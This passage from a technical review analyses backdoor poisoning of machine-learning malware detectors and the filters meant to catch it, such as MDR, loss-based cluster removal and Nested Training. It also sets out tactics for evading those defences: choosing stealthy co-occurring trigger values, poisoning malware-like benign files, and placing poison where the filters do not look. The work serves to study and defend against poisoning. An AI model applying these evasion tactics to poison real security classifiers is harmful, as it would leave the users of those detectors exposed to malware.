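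Three results show almost no trade-off between attack success and evading the filter. Fixed-position values had 93.7% attack success and 6.3% recall on EMBER 2018, and 92.7% and 29.1% on EMBER2024. Partly co-occurring values worked even better for the attacker on EMBER2024, with 98.9% attack success and 10.3% recall, but their attack success on EMBER 2018 was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Fully co-occurring values had lower attack success than fixed-position ones on both datasets, but on EMBER 2018 they still got 87% of malware past the detector, and the filter caught none of the poisoned samples.

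Utomo and colleagues didn't retrain the detector on the filtered data, so their results don't show how often the attack would still succeed after filtering. The backdoor presumably disappeared where recall was 100%, but the filter probably changed very little where recall was below 10%.

### Why stealthy triggers are often weaker

A trigger made of common values is harder to detect but creates a weaker backdoor, as a decision tree illustrates. Suppose one leaf contains every training file with the trigger's values. If the values are rare, the leaf might hold 1,200 poisoned files and nothing else, so the tree labels everything in the leaf benign. If the values are common, the leaf might also hold 3,000 clean benign files and 2,000 malicious ones. The poisoned files then raise the benign share only from 60% to 68%, and the model still needs other features to classify these files.

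In this example, the malicious files that share the trigger's values weaken the attack because their label contradicts the poison's. The 3,000 clean benign files have the same label as the poison, so they don't weaken it, but they do make it harder to detect with a filter that inspects only benign-labelled files. Detectability therefore depends on how many benign files share the trigger's values, while attack strength also depends on how many malicious files do. Values that are common in benign software are often common in malware too, which would explain why triggers that are harder to detect usually make weaker attacks. A trigger can be both strong and hard to detect if its values are common in benign software but not in malware.

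Statistical theory supports the general trade-off. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study an attacker who moves a share ρ of the training samples by a fixed amount and gives them the wrong label. If the shift is large enough compared with the distance between the two classes, the model's error on triggered inputs is at most

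R/ρ + C(h/ρ)^α.

R is the model's average error on data like its training set, and C and α are constants that depend on how one measures error. The trigger enters through h, the share of clean data that lies more than a quarter of the shift's length from its class average, measured along the direction of the shift. (The bound uses whichever class has the larger share.)

The poison and the clean data interfere less the further apart they are. For example, with ρ = 0.02, α = 1 and bell-shaped data, a shift of 8 standard deviations makes h about 4.6%, so h/ρ is 2.3 and the bound is useless. A shift of 16 standard deviations makes h about 0.006%, and h/ρ falls to 0.003.

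*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It assumes that the victim trains the best possible classifier for the poisoned data. At any point x, that classifier has to weigh the poison against the clean data there, and the poison's share of the total is

ρq(x) / (ρq(x) + (1 − ρ)p(x)),

where p and q are the densities of clean and triggered samples. The attacker wants this share to be high for triggered inputs and low for clean ones, which favours regions where clean data is scarce. An isolation forest searches the same regions.

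Both analyses concern general classifiers. Wang, Kundu and colleagues also assume wrong labels, so their bound doesn't apply directly to clean-label poisoning.

### Strong triggers that don't look extreme

Wang, Kundu and colleagues also prove that a shift of a given length is most effective in the direction where the clean data varies least. If the data doesn't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift along it can succeed, because no clean sample is shifted that way.

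Malware features can have directions like this without any extreme values. If two features almost always rise and fall together, a file with a fairly high value for one and a fairly low value for the other may be unlike any clean file, although each value is common. A model can learn to recognise this mismatch. The spectral signatures method uses the direction of greatest variation, so it could miss the mismatch, and an isolation forest might need several well-placed cuts to isolate the file. This may be how the fixed-position and partly co-occurring triggers stayed effective, but Utomo and colleagues didn't measure how many clean files matched them. They also didn't test SPECTRE's whitening, which was designed to make low-variance directions visible.

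Making a trigger more extreme also stops paying off. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers trained on mislabelled poison. They varied the strength a of the trigger in the training data but kept it fixed in the test data. To a good approximation, and for one common measure of error, the weight that the classifier learns to put on the trigger is

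Aa / (B + Ca²),

where A, B and C don't depend on a. The weight rises at first, peaks at a = √(B/C) and then falls. Very strongly marked samples are so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and that small weight does little for the weaker trigger in the test data. Attack success also peaked and then fell in their experiments on CIFAR-10, both for logistic regression and for a ResNet.

The malware experiments used the same trigger values in training and testing, so the trigger's predicted effect is its weight multiplied by a, or Aa²/(B + Ca²). As a grows, this effect levels off instead of falling. Past a certain point, making the trigger more extreme barely strengthens it and makes it easier to detect.

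Decision trees have a simpler version of this limit. A test such as "more than 10 sections" sends a file with 12 sections the same way as a file with 90, but an isolation forest is much more likely to isolate the file with 90. So a moderate trigger value can be as effective as an extreme one if few clean files lie just beyond the cut.

### Which benign files carry the trigger

Attack success depended at least as much on which files were poisoned as on which values the trigger used. On EMBER2024, triggers with rare values got 15.7% of malware past the detector when the poison was in random files and 99.1% when it was in malware-like files. With partly co-occurring values, the share rose from 11.4% to 98.9%.

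Training on a benign file that resembles malware pushes the model more strongly to learn the trigger, because the file's other features point towards the wrong label. This idea comes from *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

In gradient boosting with the usual loss function, a benign file that the model gives a 0.6 probability of being malware has 30 times as much influence on the next tree as one with a probability of 0.02. If most randomly chosen files are easy to classify, a thousand random files may have less influence than a few dozen difficult ones. That would explain why every trigger type was weak when placed in random files on EMBER2024, where the best trigger type got only 17.4% of malware past the detector.

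Xin and colleagues point out that an attacker who chooses files this way has to know how the detector represents files and has to find enough benign software that naturally resembles malware.

The choice of files had far less effect on the isolation forest. For the rare-value and co-occurring types, recall changed by less than 2 percentage points. For fixed-position values, recall fell from 26.3% to 6.3% on EMBER 2018, the largest change, but rose slightly on EMBER2024. The forest uses only feature values, so it can't use the conflict between those values and the label that makes these files useful to an attacker. Defences based on the model's loss can use that conflict, at least in principle.

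### From feature vectors to working programs

Utomo and colleagues changed numbers in feature vectors without modifying any executables. They limited the triggers to features that an attacker could plausibly edit, but didn't check that a working program could have all the chosen values at once. Co-occurring values are the safest in this respect because existing programs already contain them together. A rare combination might be impossible in a valid file. Editing a real program can also change features the attacker meant to leave alone. For example, adding a section makes the file larger.

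The attacker also chose the triggers using the defender's own training data, which showed which values were rare and which occurred together. A real attacker would have to estimate this from another collection of files. Rare values should be easy to find in any large collection, but closely matching the defender's benign software is harder. Triggers made of co-occurring values might therefore be somewhat easier to detect in practice than these results suggest.

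LightGBM was the only model tested. The recall figures may carry over fairly well to other models, because the filters didn't use the detector's predictions after the 32 features had been chosen. Stealthier triggers usually weaken the attack, but this may not hold for other models. In the unrestricted tests by Severi and colleagues, co-occurring triggers, which are stealthier, were the strongest type against EmberNN.

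## Filters restricted to the features a model relies on

In the comparison by Utomo and colleagues, an isolation forest limited to 32 selected features caught nearly all the poison with rare values but almost none of the poison with co-occurring values. So narrowing the search helps, but the filter also needs a way to recognise poison with ordinary values. Two defences attempt this. One looks for benign-looking values that many files share and tests whether those values can make malware look safe. The other sorts the benign files into clusters and looks for clusters that a model trained without them misclassifies.

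### Why start with the important features

A trigger works only if it changes the model's predictions, so attackers have good reason to build it from features that strongly influence them. Severi and colleagues point out that earlier attacks chose features by estimated importance, and that a defender can make the same estimate and search only the features that rank highly. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), by the same group, provides some support for this approach. In its attacks on network-traffic classifiers, triggers made of randomly chosen features occasionally worked, but they did worse overall than triggers chosen by importance.

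Attackers have less choice of trigger features with Windows files. The triggers in the original filter tests on EMBER used all 17 features that the researchers' tool could edit, regardless of their importance. If those 17 had been drawn at random from EMBER's 2,351 features, there would have been a 79% chance that none was among the 32 most important. The isolation forest found every rare-value poison using only those 32, so at least one trigger feature must have been among them.

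If a filter covers only some of a trigger's features, the values it checks may be common in clean files, even though the full combination is rare and the model can learn it. Suppose a trigger has 17 values, each found in 30% of 294,000 clean benign files, independently of the others. Practically none of those files has all 17 values. But if the filter covers only eight of the trigger's features, about 19 clean files will match the poison on those features. With five features, about 700 will match, and with three, about 7,900, which is more than the 6,000 poisoned files in the original tests.

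### How many features to keep

There is no principled way to choose how many features to keep. Severi and colleagues used 32 features for their first filters on EMBER and 16 for their later defence. On network traffic, they cut about 1,100 features to four. They say they want to cover the likely trigger features while keeping the clustering manageable. They suggest tuning the number of features until it gives a sensible number of clusters, but that doesn't guarantee that the selected features include the trigger.

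The ranking can also be uninformative beyond the first few features. The later defence uses importance scores based on entropy, which measure how much a feature's tests in a decision tree reduce the mixing of the two classes. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* reports that such scores were strongly positive for only one to three features, while SHAP scores were spread more evenly. If the fourth and fortieth features both score close to zero, small chance variations in the data determine which of them a filter examines.

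### Importance scores from a poisoned model

The first EMBER filters took their importance scores from a model trained on clean data. A defender without clean data has to take them from a model that may already contain the backdoor, and attackers can distort such scores. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) tests this on three linear methods that penalise large weights. LASSO sets most weights to zero and selects the features that remain, ridge regression spreads the weight over many features, and the elastic net combines the two. After very few poisoned samples were added, the features selected by LASSO and the elastic net matched their original selections little more than random choices would, while ridge was more resistant. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data, not the real training set.

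The paper discusses selecting more features as one remedy, but this would weaken a filter that depends on having few. The attack also differs from a backdoor, which can't disturb the model as freely because it has to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

An ordinary backdoor probably has little effect on a ranking of features by average absolute attribution. Suppose 6,000 of 600,000 training files are poisoned, and a trigger feature has an attribution of −1 in each of them and roughly zero in the rest. Its average absolute attribution is about 0.01. A feature that moves every prediction up or down by 0.2 scores 20 times as high, although it affects the predictions for poisoned files much less. A trigger made of features that a clean model ignores could therefore dominate the predictions for poisoned files without ranking in the top 32. Examining each file's attributions separately avoids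 this averaging.

### Make Data Reliable: finding the trigger first

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, built a filter on these per-file attributions. Their method, MDR, tries to identify the trigger itself and then removes every file that carries it:

1. Drop the features that hardly vary.
2. Using a surrogate model and SHAP, list the feature values in each file that push its prediction strongly towards benign.
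3. Count how many of these values each pair of files has in common.
4. Treat the files as points in a network, linked more strongly the more values they share, and divide them into communities. The Louvain algorithm does this by looking for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest.
5. Take the values that hold each community together, write them into the feature vectors of known malware and run the model on the result. The community whose values make malware look most benign is the suspect.
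6. Among combinations of the suspect community's values, find the one most concentrated there and treat it as the trigger.
7. Remove every file that contains this combination.

For step 6, Wang and colleagues score a combination t as

score(t) = (occurrences of t inside the suspect community) / (occurrences of t outside it).

Suppose the suspect community has 7,000 files, 6,000 of them poisoned. A combination found in those 6,000 files and in 20 others scores 300. A common compiler setting found in 6,500 files of the community and 60,000 others scores about 0.1. Seventeen values have 131,071 possible combinations and 32 have more than four billion, which is presumably why the method slides a window over the list of values.

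The score would be a poor detector by itself. Files made with an unusual installer may share a combination of values that occurs nowhere else, and that combination would score higher than the trigger. Step 5 has to rule out such communities by checking how the values affect malware, which the general-purpose filters ignore. An installer's values might make malware look slightly more benign, but a successful trigger does so reliably because the model has learned it. Training the surrogate on the poisoned data helps with this step, since a surrogate that had not learned the backdoor could point to the wrong community.

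Some community will always rank as the most suspicious, even in clean data, so the method also needs a criterion for deciding that there is no trigger. The researchers' experiments included a run on unpoisoned EMBER data.

### What the 99% covers

*Make Data Reliable* reports that MDR removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned samples, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, across datasets and attack conditions. The datasets are EMBER and the Contagio collection of PDF files, according to the paper's code page. The two attacks come from Severi and colleagues' original paper. One picks each trigger value independently, which tends to produce a trigger with rare values, and the other picks values that occur together. The data folder names suggest triggers of 8 and 17 features for EMBER and 16 for the PDFs.

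This is the highest recall reported for co-occurring triggers in any of the tests discussed here, and the way MDR works gives some reason to believe it. MDR only needs the poisoned files to share several strongly benign values, which a co-occurring trigger provides, even if the files don't look unusual.

The low false-positive rate is harder to reconcile with earlier findings. MDR removes every file that contains the trigger, including clean files that match it by chance. In a training set with 294,000 clean benign files, a rate of 0.1% allows 294 of these removals, or about 600 if the rate also counts clean malware. Severi and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of clean matches for their co-occurring triggers. If 3,000 benign files matched, the false-removal rate for benign files would be about 1%. The triggers in the MDR tests probably had far fewer matches, so the result may not extend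 to triggers that match more clean files.

Drebin is not among the datasets, and the method may not transfer to it unchanged. A string found in 1% of apps has a variance of about 0.01, so dropping low-variance features in step 1 could remove most of Drebin's 545,000 dimensions, including a trigger made of rare strings. If the detector still used those strings, the backdoor would survive because the filter would no longer check them.

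Scale is another open problem. Comparing every pair among 300,000 benign files takes 45 billion comparisons, and 30 million files would take 10,000 times as many. A company with a large feed would have to compare only a sample of its files or find a faster method.

### Hidden-layer filters on botnet traffic

Before proposing their own defence in 2024, Severi and colleagues tested the older filters again, this time on the hidden-layer values of a neural network, which they had not done in their work on EMBER. The task was to detect a botnet in CTU-13, a public collection of network traffic, and the poisoned samples were correctly labelled. The table gives the average number of poisoned samples caught over five trials, as reported in the 2025 conference version. The last column assumes about 143,000 training samples, which the published poisoning rates imply.

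| Poisons planted | Samples removed | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 714 (0.5%) | 400 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 714 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 4.8 | did not finish | 5 |
| 7,152 (5%) | 400 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 20 |
| 7,152 (5%) | 1,000 | 54.4 | did not finish | 50 |

Spectral signatures did almost exactly as well as chance. SPECTRE did somewhat better at 5% poisoning, but it removed only 32 of 7,152 poisons and usually failed to complete when set to remove more samples. Activation clustering did not find the poison at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. It kept singling out clusters of 20 to 100 samples, far smaller than the number of poisons.

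Severi and colleagues suspect that the filters fail because small, fully connected networks produce different representations from the large image networks these filters were designed for. The correct labels could also be the cause. The test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that a hidden layer isn't enough for the filters to work.

### Growing a trusted set by loss

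The new defence works on any type of model and needs no clean reference data. It does assume that all the poison is among the samples labelled benign:

1. Train a decision tree on the suspect data and keep the features with the highest entropy scores.
2. Cluster the benign samples on those features with OPTICS, a density-based method that can find clusters of different densities and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
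3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean. Train a model on it together with all the malicious samples.
4. Compute the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, so a cluster that resembles the trusted benign data should have a low one.
5. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the trusted set, 5% of all clusters at a time, and retrain the model after each addition.
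6. Stop when the trusted set contains 80% of the clusters.
7. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values drawn from trusted samples.

This invented example has five clusters and 10,000 benign-labelled files, of which 200 (2%) are poisoned. Cluster D holds old disk utilities that resemble malware because they write directly to the disk. With so few clusters, the defender adds one per round.

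| Cluster | Files | Poisoned | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Loss in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0 | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| B | 2,700 | 0 | 0.10 | trusted | trusted |
| C | 1,500 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | trusted |
| D | 570 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| E | 230 | 200 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.30 |

If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, a loss of 0.10 means the model gives a file a 90% probability of being benign, and 1.40 means 25%. D's loss falls from round to round because B and C contain some related software. E's loss hardly changes because the model cannot learn from the trusted files that the trigger is harmless. After round 3, D joins the trusted set, which then has four of the five clusters. The defender discards E, which removes all 200 poisoned files and 30 clean ones, a false-removal rate of 0.3%.

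Suppose instead that the trigger uses values common in benign software, and that E's loss in round 1 is 0.08. E then joins the trusted set first, followed by B and C. The defender discards D, which removes no poison and loses 570 clean files, or 5.8% of the clean data. The same thing would happen if the poisoned files were scattered through A or B instead of forming their own cluster.

### Results on network traffic

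The botnet tests confirm both parts of this example. They include a conspicuous trigger that copies a block of connections into the traffic, and a stealthier one generated by a statistical model to fit the normal dependencies in the data. The table gives ranges over five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, with the defender discarding the last 20% of clusters.

| Model and trigger | Poison recall | F1 on test data | False alarms |
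|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, conspicuous | 97–100% | 86–97% | 0.02–0.21% |
| Boosted trees, stealthy | 35–69% | 89–93% | 0.07–0.18% |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 68–89% | 46–65% | 0.8–1.6% |

For boosted trees with the conspicuous trigger, the defence lowered attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. The stealthier poison evaded the defence much more often, though Severi and colleagues note that its attack was also weaker. Recall and accuracy were both much worse for the neural network. This might be because the loss ranking depends on the quality of the model that computes it, and this network had to start from a single cluster of benign traffic.

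Patching kept more of the data than discarding did, but removed less of the backdoor. Attack success on the boosted trees was around 10% at four of the five poisoning rates. Patching's average F1 was only slightly higher, at 93% against 92% for discarding, and it had the higher F1 at only two of the five rates. It produced fewer false alarms at four of the five rates.

### Results on EMBER

On EMBER, Severi and colleagues selected 16 features. Loss-based removal reduced attack success from 24.5–98.7% to 5.6–7.0% for rare-value triggers, and from 3.9–49.0% to 1.4–1.8% for co-occurring triggers. The detectors had a false-positive rate of about 2% after the defence.

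This result is worse than the isolation forest's against rare values in the group's first tests, where accuracy on triggered malware returned to at least 99.2%. It is much better against co-occurring values, since the isolation forest had left almost all of that poison in place.

The success with co-occurring triggers is somewhat surprising. A clean model should treat values common in benign software as evidence that a file is benign, so the poisoned files should have a low loss and enter the trusted set early. Perhaps many of these files were unusual in other ways, or a weak backdoor may disappear once a moderate share of the poisoned files is removed. As with the earlier filters, some of the improvement may also come from retraining on fewer benign files.

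Patching often failed on EMBER, probably because it overwrites only the most important features, and the trigger may include several others. A patched file would keep those trigger values along with its benign label, so the model could still learn part of the trigger from it. Network traffic had few influential features, so patching was more likely to cover the trigger there.

### What discarded benign files cost

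A false-positive rate of 2% would be hard to accept in a security product. On a computer with 5,000 harmless programs, it would produce about 100 false alarms. The baseline EMBER detector, set to flag fewer than 0.1% of benign files, would produce fewer than five. Severi and colleagues say that security models face hard limits on false positives, and they reject defences with mathematical guarantees partly for that reason.

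Loss-based removal is especially likely to cause false alarms because it discards high-loss benign clusters, which the current model misclassifies as malware. These clusters may contain poison, but they may also contain backup tools, installers that unpack compressed code or the disk utilities in cluster D. A detector most needs these examples to learn that such programs can be harmless. Discarding a random 5% of benign files would probably do less damage than discarding the 5% that look most like malware.

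A different risk with MDR is that it could erase every version of a product from the training data if the clean files that match the trigger all come from that product. The overall false-removal rate would stay tiny, but the vendor's customers would get all the false alarms.

New software also makes poisoned samples harder to filter out. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues consider detectors that their owners retrain periodically as software and networks change. Legitimate samples from a newly installed application can differ from everything in the old training data, as poisoned samples can, and existing methods for detecting change may confuse the two. A filter that discards the legitimate samples removes the data that retraining was meant to add, so the detector stays out of date and will keep raising false alarms on the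 new application.

The fixed 80% threshold always discards a fifth of the clusters, whether or not the data contains poison. Those clusters may hold much less than a fifth of the files, because the largest cluster always stays, but rare kinds of software also end up in small clusters.

### How an attacker could respond

Severi and colleagues discuss four ways an attacker who knows about the cluster defence might try to evade it. They give arguments for how hard each would be but tested none of them.

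An attacker could build the trigger from less important features, which the filter does not examine. The researchers argue that it is hard to find enough of these features that can also be edited, and that a trigger made from them would probably be weaker. The results for triggers built from random features of network traffic support this on average, but some of those triggers worked, and an attacker can test several privately and use the best.

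An attacker could also try to place the poison in the largest cluster, which the defence trusts from the start. Severi and colleagues consider this hard because the attacker would need a good estimate of the defender's data, and they say that no existing attack deliberately targets dense regions. They may understate the risk, because their own co-occurring triggers use combinations found in many clean files, although those files need not belong to the largest cluster.

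Using several triggers would spread the poison over many clusters, but each trigger would then appear in fewer training files, and the model would learn it less well. How much protection this gives depends on the model. In the group's unrestricted tests on LightGBM, 1,500 poisoned files were nearly as effective as 12,000.

The attacker's remaining option is to add high-loss noise to other clusters, so that the poisoned clusters rank below them and enter the trusted set. The researchers say this is easier, but it requires changing so much of the training data that the attack might be noticed.

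The defence also trusts every sample labelled malicious. *Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant small patterns in harmless Android apps that lead antivirus engines to label them as malware. Even without a backdoor, such labels could teach the model that some ordinary software is malicious. The model would then give clean clusters of similar software a high loss, and the defender would discard them.

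### Nested Training and noise

Other defences add noise to the features. Nested Training, for example, trains an ensemble of models and looks for samples on which this noise has an unusually large effect. If a model classifies a file as benign mainly because of a trigger, changing a few of the trigger's values can reverse the prediction. An ordinary benign file is usually less sensitive to such changes because many other features also indicate that it is benign.

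Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, tested Nested Training on EMBER with two types of model. It removed most of the poison and raised accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%. But they also found that triggered malware often evaded detectors that had never been poisoned, and Nested Training raised the accuracy of those detectors from 3.57% to the same 93.2%. The starting accuracies are almost identical, so low initial accuracy is not good evidence of a backdoor, and the recovery can't be credited entirely to removing poison. The method seems to make the detector less sensitive to these feature values in general, which is useful but different from filtering.

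Yudin and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single model that is already poisoned. They make many noisy copies of an incoming sample at each of several noise levels and average the model's raw malware score over the copies. At noise level s, the change is

100 × |m(s) − m(0)| / |m(0)|,

where m(s) is the average score at that level and m(0) the score without noise. They expect the largest changes for samples with a trigger, smaller ones for legitimate new software and the smallest for familiar samples. Preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware showed a clear difference between triggered samples and new software. The noise level needs care, because too little leaves the trigger intact and too much disturbs everything.

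This method inspects files that a deployed detector receives. It would be less effective on clean-label poison in the training set, since a poisoned benign file may still be classified as benign after the noise destroys its trigger. The signal should be strongest for poisoned files that resemble malware, which also make the strongest backdoors.

### Removing dimensions from the detector

The filters described so far restrict features only when searching for poison, and the final detector still uses all of them. A defender can also train the detector itself on fewer dimensions, so that fewer are available for a trigger. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning-based Malware Detection Models and Countermeasures* (2022) reports an attack that succeeded up to 80.5% of the time when 14% of the training data was poisoned, a far higher poisoning rate than in most of the EMBER tests. Dimension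 reduction lowered attack success by 76%. The best attack's success rate would therefore fall to 4.5% if that figure is in percentage points, or to about 19% if it is a relative reduction.

This approach avoids the problem of a trigger that lies partly outside the filter's search, because the model can't learn from features it never receives. However, it doesn't protect the features that remain, and an attacker can move the trigger there. Reducing dimensions may work better alongside another defence. When Tian and colleagues compressed EMBER's value ranges, for example, several defences that had failed before began to work.

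### Evidence from deployed systems

None of the experiments discussed here tested a filter on a security company's live feed. Researchers tested MDR, Nested Training and the cluster defence only on existing datasets into which they had planted the poison. The October 2026 comparison by Utomo and colleagues is the most recent test of filters on EMBER data, but it covers neither MDR nor the cluster defence. The comparison would be a demanding test for both because some of its triggers got more than 90% of malware past the detector while the isolation forest missed most of the poison.

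On a live feed, these methods would have to handle much more data than EMBER contains, benign software that changes from week to week, and an unknown amount of poison. Because that amount is unknown, a company can't calculate poison recall directly, but it could plant harmless test samples with a known trigger in a private copy of the feed and count how many the filter catches. The filter's side effects are easier to measure. A company could run the filter on its current data, have analysts examine a sample of the discarded files, and compare false alarms on next month's software with and without filtering.
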